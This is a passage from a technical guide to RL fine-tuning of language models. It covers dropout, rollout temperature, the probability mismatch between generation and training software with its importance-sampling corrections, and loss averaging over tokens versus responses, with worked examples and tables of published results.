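Dropout sets a random selection of a network's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) to zero on each forward pass, which helps prevent overfitting in ordinary training. With dropout on, the same weights give the same text different log-probabilities each time. Huang and colleagues turned it off because this variation makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves PPO's ratios away from 1 in the first pass over a batch.

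Even modest noise in the log-probabilities can push PPO's probability ratios outside the clipping range. Suppose dropout gives each log-probability a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two passes then has a standard deviation of 0.14, and about 16% of ratios fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 before the policy's weights change. Clipping then removes the gradient from some of those tokens at random.

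PyTorch applies dropout in training mode but not in evaluation mode, so a program that generates in evaluation mode and updates in training mode compares log-probabilities computed without dropout to noisy ones computed with it. Setting every dropout rate to zero in the model's configuration is safer than relying on the mode. Huang and colleagues also switched dropout off for supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, though only for consistency.

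A developer can test for dropout by running one batch through the trainer twice without updating the weights. The log-probabilities from the two runs should match, apart from rounding. Before the first update, the policy has the same weights as the reference model, so each token's KL term should be zero.

### Choosing the rollout temperature

Besides applying the temperature correctly, implementers must choose its value. A low temperature makes the responses to a prompt so similar that GRPO has little to compare, while a high one produces many mistakes. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) observes that most earlier work either overlooked the setting or used one value throughout. Several experiments from 2025 did compare temperatures, using verifiable rewards and mostly mathematics problems.

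The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compares rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 on an early version of its 32-billion-parameter model. Both runs used 64 prompts per batch, 16 responses per prompt and a 16K-token limit, and the team tested both models at 0.6. The model trained at 0.6 started with lower entropy and learned more slowly. At 1.0, test accuracy was lower in the early steps but ended higher. The evidence is two learning curves on AIME 2025, with eight attempts per problem. Both runs also had a controller that strengthened an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below 0.2, so the harm from a low temperature might have been greater without it.

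*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* adds a middle value. Its authors trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics at three temperatures, with one update per batch and no KL penalty, and again tested every model at 0.6:

| Training temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
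| 0.6 | starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | falls from 0.40 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The evidence against a temperature of 0.6 is stronger than the evidence against 1.0. Training at 0.6 gave the lowest score on all four tests and trailed the other two temperatures by more than four points on AIME 2025. Those two were level on that test, but 0.85 beat 1.0 by 2.3 points on AIME 2024. With 64 attempts per problem, the difference between two AIME 2024 scores has a standard deviation of about one point from sampling noise alone, and each temperature had only one training run.

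The paper suggests choosing the temperature that keeps the "temperature-adjusted entropy", which is computed after dividing the logits by the temperature, near 0.3. A developer who logs the unscaled entropy would be aiming at a different target. In the two-token example, the entropy is 0.37 at temperature 1 and 0.21 at 0.7.

A rule based on entropy might carry over to another model, unlike a fixed temperature. In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and diversity (the share of four-word sequences in the responses that were distinct) at a range of temperatures before training. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 held steady from about 0.6 to 1.4, fell a little up to 1.55, and had collapsed at 1.7. The researchers recommend starting training at the temperature where accuracy just begins to fall, which was 1.4 for Qwen3-4B but 0.7 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek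 had trained to reason. In their comparison, the common settings of 0.6 and 1.0 were too low, and performance declined.

The best temperature also moved during training. As the policy grew more certain, its responses became less diverse at the same setting, so An and colleagues raised the temperature at each stage to restore the original diversity:

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
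| Seven billion parameters | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Four billion parameters | 1.4 | 1.45 | 1.5 |

A run with a constant temperature did worse. The final models also needed a higher temperature at test time than the original Qwen3, so comparing them at one fixed temperature could have understated the gain. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from Nvidia, likewise found that higher temperatures gave better rewards both early in a long training program and near its end, when the model was already strong.

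These results are weak guidance for training against a reward model, because higher temperatures produce more unusual text, where a reward model's scores are least reliable. Huang and colleagues sampled their summaries at 0.7, and the mathematics experiments are not evidence that 1.4 would have worked better.

Newer methods adjust the temperature automatically. *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) changes it during training to hold the policy's entropy steady. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the model to pick a temperature for each token. The learned temperatures were higher on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower during calculations. With a method like this, the program has to save the temperature with every token and divide that token's logits by the same value during the update, because a single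 temperature in the trainer's configuration file no longer applies to every token.

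## When generation and training software disagree on probabilities

The program that generates responses and the program that trains on them can give the same token different probabilities, even when the weights are identical, the temperature is applied correctly and dropout is off. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. The policy then learns from text generated by a slightly different policy. Nearly all the evidence about this mismatch comes from training with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics.

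### Why the probabilities differ

Generation produces one token at a time for many responses, whereas training processes whole responses at once and computes gradients. Most developers therefore generate with a program built for fast generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, and train with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Each program has its own kernels, the routines that do arithmetic on the GPU.

Both programs compute the same mathematical function, but their results can differ because computers round, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16, the 16-bit number format that most training uses, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, because each result is rounded back down, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Real kernels keep more digits while they add, but they still round intermediate results, and small differences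 pass from layer to layer.

The generator and trainer can disagree even when they use the same kernel, because a kernel may sum in a different order when the batch size changes. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon and a line break. At most other positions in the sentence, the two nearly agreed.

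### Three probabilities for one token

PPO's ratio compares the policy during an update with the policy before it. With two programs, there are three probabilities to keep apart:

- $\mu_{\text{old}}$, from the generator when it sampled the token
- $\pi_{\text{old}}$, from the trainer under the same weights, before the update
- $\pi_\theta$, from the trainer during the update

The mismatch ratio is $k_t = \pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$, and PPO's ratio is $\rho_t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. Many programs recompute $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the trainer and ignore $k_t$. Others skip the recomputation and divide $\pi_\theta$ by $\mu_{\text{old}}$, which is called bypass.

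Truncated importance sampling keeps the two ratios separate. It multiplies each token's PPO objective by the mismatch ratio, up to a cap $C$, often 2:

$$\min(k_t, C)\cdot\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Suppose the generator gives a token a probability of 0.10, the trainer gives it 0.25 before the update and 0.275 during it, and the token's advantage is 0.5. The batch contains this token less often than the trainer's policy would produce it, so each appearance should count 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 times. PPO's ratio is 0.275/0.25 = 1.1, which is inside the clipping range, so the uncorrected objective is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Multiplying by the exact correction of 2.5 gives 1.375, while capping the correction at 2 gives 1.10. The cap introduces some bias but prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating the update.

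Masked importance sampling removes a token from the loss if its ratio is beyond the limit. With a limit of 2, this token would contribute nothing.

With bypass, the ratio for this token is already 2.5 before the weights change, so PPO's clipping removes the token's gradient at the first step.

### How errors multiply over a response

A token-level correction fixes the probability of the next token given the text so far. It doesn't account for how likely the trainer's policy was to write that text. A sequence-level correction does, by multiplying the mismatch ratios of all the tokens in a response, but the product can vary enormously. If the logarithm of each ratio has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the product behaves as follows:

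| Response length in tokens | Standard deviation of the log product | Factor at one standard deviation | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 7.4 | 2% |

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights $w$ are spread. The documentation of Swift, a training library, defines it as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}$$

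It is 1 when all weights are equal and approaches 0 when a few responses carry nearly all the weight. Capping or masking the product limits this concentration, but capping also weakens the correction, and masking can discard most of the batch.

### The first diagnosis

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified the problem in August while training Qwen2.5-32B on 32 GPUs. For some tokens, the generator gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave 0. They patched vLLM to return the probabilities it had sampled from and to compute its last layer in 32-bit precision. According to their later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), this reduced the gap but didn't close it, so they turned to truncated importance sampling.

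The benefit of truncated importance sampling depended on the setting. It improved training of the 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. It didn't always help a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose probability gaps were smaller, but it did no harm. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mismatch may have been negligible even for the 32-billion-parameter model. In a separate GSM8K test of recomputation, bypass, uncapped weights and capped weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, only capped weights worked consistently.

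Yao and colleagues also found that the maximum gap was larger when the two programs differed more in how they split the model across GPUs, and when responses were longer. Part of the increase with length is expected, because the maximum over more tokens tends to be larger.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported four GRPO runs that collapsed while training Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools in its reasoning. Some runs made one update per batch and others made four. The single-update runs collapsed too, which suggested that reusing old data was not the cause and led the team to examine the mismatch.

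### More precise 16-bit numbers

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) proposed changing the number format instead of the loss. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses ten of them for precision and BF16 only seven. The next representable number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. However, BF16 can represent values up to about 10³⁸, while FP16 only reaches about 66,000 and rounds very small gradients to zero. Multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number, prevents most of this rounding to zero.

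Before training, Qi and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to generate 32 responses to each problem in two competition sets. The mismatch between generation and training probabilities, measured over whole responses, was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. Benchmark accuracy hardly differed between the two formats, so FP16's advantage in training did not come from a better starting model.

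For the training test, they kept 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. They ran it in two training libraries, verl and Oat:

| Format and method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| BF16, GRPO | Collapsed after peaking at 73% (verl) and 84% (Oat) |
| BF16, GRPO with token-level capping | Collapsed after peaking at 82% (verl) and 88% (Oat) |
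| BF16, GRPO with sequence-level masking | Stable but slow, peaking at 95% |
| FP16, policy gradient with uncapped importance weights | Stable, reaching 99% |

In FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically. Training in BF16 while generating in 32-bit precision was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long. The advantage of FP16 held for a 14-billion-parameter model, a Llama-based model and a mixture-of-experts model.

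Reducing the mismatch itself also addresses a problem that reweighting does not fix. Training optimizes the trainer's probabilities, but users receive text from the generator, and the best weights for one program may not be the best for the other.

### Making the two programs agree exactly

Some developers remove the mismatch altogether by using the same kernels in both programs and fixing the order of every sum, so that the result doesn't depend on the batch. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run of this kind with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. Over 100 steps, that run reached a higher reward than one with mismatched kernels, but was 2.4 times slower.

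*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reduced the slowdown. On a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the average step took 1,534 seconds, 25% longer than the 1,225 seconds with the standard software. But over 50 steps of mathematics training, the reward did not meaningfully improve.

Fifty steps may be too few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports much longer experiments with VeXact, a generator whose log-probabilities match the FSDP trainer's bit for bit. Replacing VeXact with vLLM and changing nothing else isolates the effect of the mismatch.

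The simplest test trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch. With vLLM, training improved until about step 280, after which the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the validation reward, on AIME 2024, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the validation reward reached 0.534. Training Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model (one without experts), was also much more stable with VeXact.

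GRPO brings in clipping and several updates per batch. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on the problems that Qi and colleagues had selected, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens:

| Generator and old probability | Training reward |
| --- | --- |
| VeXact | Stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputed in the trainer | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, then drops to near zero after step 1,665 |
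| vLLM, bypass | Falls to about 0.4 and stays above zero |

VeXact stayed stable with two other seeds and was more stable on a second dataset and on a small Llama model. This is the strongest evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run.

The study also examined why each use of vLLM failed. Recomputation shifted the loss differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages, so the error was systematic rather than random. The usual KL estimate, which compares the trainer's old and new probabilities, stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. In an early GSM8K test, 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction after an update with bypass, compared with none with VeXact. These tokens became less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one. The paper's explanation, which fits the result but remains a hypothesis,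 is that the optimizer exploits numerical quirks of the trainer that are absent from the generator.

VeXact also provides a standard for judging corrections. The correction that matched it most closely combined a token-level cap of 2 with rejection of any response whose accumulated mismatch was too large. Basing the rejection on $k_t$ worked better than basing it on $\pi_\theta/\mu_{\text{old}}$, which also includes changes in the policy itself.

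The rejection threshold of 0.001 is easy to misapply because the paper's formula sums $k_t - 1 - \log k_t$ over the response rather than averaging it. Over 1,000 tokens, a sum of 0.001 allows a typical log-probability error of only about 0.0014 per token, whereas an average of 0.001 would allow about 0.045. A developer who copies the threshold should check whether the library computes the sum or the average.

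### When the programs choose different experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, which changes the input to every later layer.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B. They compared the log-probabilities of up to 256 candidate next tokens at each of 6,000 positions:

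| Difference in log-probability | Dense | Mixture of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The standard deviation was 0.457 where they disagreed in at least seven layers and 0.240 where they agreed in every layer. Even 0.240 is three times the figure for the dense model. Different choices earlier in the text may explain some of this, but the measurements can't isolate that effect. Yu and colleagues did not test routing replay, a remedy that records the generator's choices and makes the trainer use the same experts.

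They also questioned the fixed cap. Let $p_t$ be the trainer's old probability and $\epsilon_t$ the difference between the two programs' log-odds, where log-odds means $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Then

$$k_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\epsilon_t}$$

With a log-odds difference of 1, the mismatch ratio is 2.37 for a token with $p_t = 0.2$ but only 1.02 for one with $p_t = 0.99$. A cap of 2 therefore lowers the first ratio but not the second, although the log-odds difference is the same. In the measurements, the spread of $\epsilon_t$ varied by less than a factor of two across confidence levels. Yu and colleagues therefore proposed calibrated importance sampling, which caps the ratio at $1 + 2.3(1-p_t)$. A small floor on $1-p_t$ keeps rounding errors from triggering the cap when the token is almost certain. The token in the earlier example, with $p_t = 0.25$, would have a cap of 2.73 and keep its full weight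 of 2.5.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K for 87 steps, comparing ten methods with three seeds each. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks for eight of the methods, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 ± 1.2 | 35.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 |
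| Token ratio capped at 2 | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 |
| Token mask outside 0.5–5 | 34.2 ± 0.6 | 36.7 ± 0.7 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| Sequence ratio capped at 2 | 32.3 ± 0.9 | 36.0 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 0.6 |
| Sequence mask outside 0.5–2 | 31.2 ± 0.7 | 36.1 ± 0.7 | 68.7 ± 0.2 |
| FP16, no correction | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.3 |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

The calibrated cap had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over the token mask was small on the first two. Yu and colleagues also chose the cap's settings on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, while the other methods used their published defaults.

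A poorly chosen correction did far more harm than no correction. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced average accuracy to 8.9%, well below the untrained model's 28.9%. Adding a lower limit to the calibrated cap reduced average accuracy to 6.0%.

### How far the studies agree

In the VeXact experiments, uncorrected mismatch destroyed training. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the uncorrected runs stayed stable but learned less, finishing between 1.3 and 3.8 points behind the best method. Run length can explain much of this difference, since a short run may end before training collapses. Yu and colleagues stopped after 87 steps and limited responses to 1,024 tokens, while the VeXact study's mixture-of-experts run didn't deteriorate until about step 280, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens.

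Run length may also explain why FP16 kept training from collapsing for Qi and colleagues but added almost nothing for Yu and colleagues, whose runs did not collapse even without it. Qi and colleagues also combined FP16 with an importance-sampling correction in all their mixture-of-experts experiments, whereas Yu and colleagues tested FP16 alone.

The studies disagree more about sequence-level corrections. Rejecting responses helped in the VeXact study and kept Qi and colleagues' BF16 run stable, both with small dense models. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, where single-token errors are much larger, the sequence mask rejected about 95% of responses, although they averaged only around 300 tokens. Token-level correction is the safer starting point for mixture-of-experts models, and a sequence mask may reject too much in any model that writes very long responses.

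The source of the mismatch also affects how well a correction works. Some systems keep generating with old weights while the trainer moves on, so the gap grows with every update. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of old weights from numerical error in 40-step runs on arithmetic puzzles. They tested score centering, a correction that subtracts the average gradient expected under the generator's probabilities. With an 8-bit generator, it matched the 46.5% accuracy of training without added mismatch. With old weights, it reached only 12.2% on its own and 32.0% when combined with capped token ratios.

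### What to log

Logging should compare $\mu_{\text{old}}$ with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, because the trainer's own KL estimate can stay flat while training fails. The ranges below are rough because they come from a few models and setups.

| Quantity | Reassuring | Worrying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of $k_t$ | 1.00 | Stays away from 1 |
| KL divergence between generator and trainer | About 0.001 and steady | Keeps rising, or exceeds 0.01 |
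| Tokens above a cap of 2 | Around 1% or less | Rising well beyond that |
| Responses rejected | A small minority | Most of the batch |
| Effective sample size | Near 1 | Below 0.5 |

When the generator samples from its full distribution, the expected value of $k_t$ is 1, so an average that stays away from 1 suggests a bug. An average of 1 doesn't prove the code correct, because a temperature error can leave it unchanged. The median of $\log k_t$ is another useful check. Yu and colleagues found it far from zero with every method, and traced this to an attention routine that let packed responses attend to one another.

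Little evidence supports the KL warning level. Jiang cites a report from the company Fireworks about a run with a divergence of around 0.013, in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed near step 20. The trend is more informative than any fixed level, because the mismatch grew before every collapse in the experiments by Qi and colleagues.

The effective sample size threshold comes from runs with old generator weights. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, and the model began to diverge from normal training at the same step. They prevented collapse by using their combined correction and copying the current weights to the generator whenever the effective sample size fell below one half. That remedy can't remove numerical error, which exists even when the weights match. For instability caused by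 numerical error, *Beyond Precision* (2026) recommends lowering the learning rate as gradient noise rises.

The largest single-token gap is an unreliable warning sign on its own. In Yu and colleagues' runs on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the calibrated cap produced a better model than no correction, even though the typical maximum of $|\log k_t|$ late in training was 26.9 with the cap and 9.5 without correction.

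## Averaging the loss over tokens or over responses

PPO gives every response token an objective value, and the program has to combine those values into one loss. Published versions of PPO differ in how they do this, which changes how much a long response counts compared with a short one. *DAPO* writes the objective as an average over tokens, and *Part I* divides by the length of each response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, add up the token values in a response without dividing.

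### Three ways to average

Let $S_i$ be the sum of the clipped objective over the tokens of response $i$, $T_i$ the number of tokens in that response, and $G$ the number of responses. Three rules are common:

$$J_{\text{sequence}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{T_i}, \qquad J_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad J_{\text{constant}} = \frac{1}{GL}\sum_i S_i$$

GRPO's standard form uses the sequence mean, and DAPO replaced it with the token mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues divide by a constant $L$, such as the length limit.

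Suppose a batch contains a correct response of 10 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a wrong response of 90 tokens with an advantage of −1. Before the first update every probability ratio is 1, so each token's objective equals its advantage. With $L = 100$, the weights are:

| Rule | Correct response, total | Wrong response, total | Correct, per token | Wrong, per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
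| Sequence mean | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.05 | −0.0056 |
| Token mean | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Constant | +0.05 | −0.45 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

Under the sequence mean, the two responses have equal weight, so a token in the short one counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The update strongly reinforces the short correct answer and weakly discourages each token of the long wrong one. Under the token mean, all tokens count equally, so 90% of the weight goes to discouraging the wrong answer. Dividing by the constant keeps those proportions but halves the update.

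Unlike the constant, the token mean makes a token's weight depend on the length of the other responses in the batch. If the responses in the next batch have 20 and 180 tokens, the token mean halves every token's weight, from 0.01 to 0.005, while the constant keeps it at 0.005.

The phrase "token-level loss" can mean either of two averages, which weight prompts differently. DAPO's formula divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group of responses, then averages over prompts. Other papers divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch. If one prompt's responses total 1,000 tokens and another's total 9,000, DAPO's formula gives the two prompts equal weight, while the batch-wide version gives the second nine times as much weight as the first.

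### How gradient accumulation changes the average

Long responses take so much memory that a GPU often can't process a whole batch at once. The program then splits the batch into partial batches, computes a gradient for each, and combines the gradients before it updates the weights. This is called gradient accumulation. If the program takes a token mean within each partial batch and averages the results, it doesn't get the token mean of the whole batch.

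Suppose the two responses in the example go into separate partial batches, with means of +1 and −1. Averaging these means gives each response half the weight, so the result is the sequence mean. This happens without an error message, even though the configuration file is still set to "token mean".

If a batch of $N$ tokens is split into $M$ partial batches, each token in a partial batch of $N_m$ tokens has a weight of $1/(M N_m)$ instead of the correct $1/N$. The two weights are equal for every token only if all partial batches have the same number of tokens. Sorting responses by length saves padding but makes the error worse, because some partial batches then contain only short responses.

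The opposite error can occur in programs that fill each partial batch up to a token limit, so that the number of responses varies. Suppose one partial batch holds nine 10-token responses and another holds a single 90-token response. Averaging the two sequence means gives each short response a weight of 1/18 and the long one a weight of 1/2. Every token then has a weight of 1/180, so a program set to use the sequence mean computes the token mean instead.

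Training on several GPUs can cause the same errors, since each GPU may average over its own responses before the software averages the gradients across GPUs. The program can avoid them by counting the tokens or responses in the whole batch first, then dividing every partial sum by that total. If the software also averages over $K$ GPUs, the program has to multiply by $K$ to compensate. Dividing by the constant $GL$ is simpler because it is known in advance, but the program still has to add the partial sums rather than average them.

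A developer can test for this by computing the loss and gradient of a small batch in one piece, then again with one response per partial batch. The results should agree apart from rounding. The responses need different lengths, since equal lengths hide the error. In the two-response example, the loss (the objective with its sign reversed) is 0.8 when computed in one piece and 0 after the faulty split.

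### The case against dividing by response length

Liu, Chen and colleagues start from what the training is meant to maximize, which is the expected reward of a response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient also contains a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

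Here $A$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the expected reward for the prompt. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. The formula doesn't divide by the length $T$. Dividing by a constant would only rescale the average gradient, but dividing by $T$ changes its direction, because length varies between responses and the policy influences it.

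Averaging the loss over each response divides it by the response's length, and the effect depends on the sign of the advantage. If two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens and the same negative advantage, this average pushes down each token of the shorter one ten times as hard, so probability shifts toward long wrong answers. Among correct answers, dividing by length favors the short ones. A policy trained this way could write longer and longer wrong answers without reasoning any better.

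The paper also examined the PPO code of five open projects. Three were general training libraries (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl), and two were attempts to train reasoning models (SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO as they write it does not. The practice is older than GRPO, so it can't have started with GRPO's formula. They suspect that it came from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length contexts, so averaging over the length means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the same line of code divides by the length of each response, which varies.

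The two reasoning projects had reported growing response length as a sign of emerging reasoning, but some of that growth may have come from the averaging.

The audit describes code from March 2025. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the token mean was verl's default by 2026. A developer can check which average a codebase uses by looking at how the averaging function sums the mask, which can depend on a single argument in a function call. Summing over the token dimension gives each response's length, while summing over both dimensions gives the number of tokens in the batch.

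### Measured effects on length and accuracy

To measure the effect, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, their version, which divides the loss by a constant and does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

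The result supports the argument about length, but the experiment removed two divisions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The paper's headline score, 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a seven-billion-parameter model, is not evidence about averaging because it comes from a Dr. GRPO run with no GRPO counterpart.

Figures in the paper's appendix suggest that the length bias explains only part of the growth in DeepSeek's own model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. These are the average lengths of the two models' responses to 500 mathematics problems, in characters, without truncated responses:

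| | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Wrong answers were already two-thirds longer than correct ones before reinforcement learning. One proposed explanation is that harder questions need longer answers and are also more often answered wrong. The length bias should lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones, yet both grew about eightfold. Learning to write longer wrong answers could also lengthen correct ones, since the same weights produce both. The wrong answers after training also come from a smaller and probably harder set of questions. Still, the simplest reading is that something besides the averaging made R1-Zero's answers longer.

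### What the token mean does to wrong answers

*DAPO* rejects the sequence mean on similar grounds. It argues that tokens in long responses have too little influence, so the policy struggles to learn the reasoning in good ones and gets too small a penalty for gibberish or repetition in bad ones. In its runs, entropy and response length grew faster under the sequence mean. The token mean barely changed the AIME 2024 score, and the paper names more stable training and healthier growth in length as the main benefits.

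The token mean has a side effect of its own when wrong answers are longer than correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues derive it for a checker that returns only two values. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The advantages of the correct responses sum to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and those of the wrong responses sum to $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, so the two sides balance under the sequence mean. The token mean multiplies each side by its average response length. If wrong responses are twice as long on average as correct ones, they get twice the total weight.

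Their alternative, balanced aggregation, takes one token mean over the responses with positive advantages and another over those with negative advantages. It then weights the two means by the number of responses on each side:

$$J_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{correct}} S_i}{N_+} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{wrong}} S_i}{N_-}$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens on the two sides. With one response on each side, this is the same as the sequence mean, so a larger group is needed to see the difference. Suppose two correct responses have 10 and 30 tokens, two wrong ones have 60 and 100, and the advantages are +1 and −1:

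| Rule | Correct, 10 tokens | Correct, 30 tokens | Wrong, 60 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Token mean | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0 |

Balanced aggregation gives equal weight to all tokens within the correct answers, and likewise within the wrong ones. But in this example, a token in a correct answer counts four times as much as one in a wrong answer, because the correct answers have 40 tokens and the wrong ones 160. If every wrong answer doubled in length, the penalty per token would halve, so part of the problem that Liu, Chen and colleagues described remains.

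The two papers use the word "bias" for different things. Liu, Chen and colleagues call a rule biased if its average gradient points in a different direction from the gradient of expected reward. By that standard, the heavy weight on long wrong answers is correct. A constant divisor preserves this weight exactly, the token mean of a large batch nearly preserves it, and balanced aggregation removes it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues call the imbalance between correct and wrong answers the bias. The first definition is mathematically the better one if the aim is an accurate average gradient, but that doesn't settle which rule trains better from a limited number of noisy samples, with clipping and several updates per batch.

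*Balanced Aggregation* reports that in its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss stayed well above zero under the token mean and close to zero under the other two rules. This confirms that wrong answers were longer, but it is weaker confirmation of the paper's analysis than the paper claims, because the value of this loss doesn't measure how well the policy is doing. In the two-response batch at the start, the token mean gives a loss of 0.8 before any training.

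### Results on mathematics

*Part I* compared the two means on the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-8B, with checked answers. On the base model, the token mean learned faster and reached higher accuracy, especially on hard problems. On the aligned model, the sequence mean did better on both measures in most settings. *Part I* suggests that an aligned model already reasons reliably, so weighting every token equally is unnecessary or even harmful, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

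Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared all three of their rules with two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Each run had 500 steps and 16 responses per prompt, and differed from the others with the same model and data only in the averaging. These are average accuracies on six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in programming, at the best point in training and at the end:

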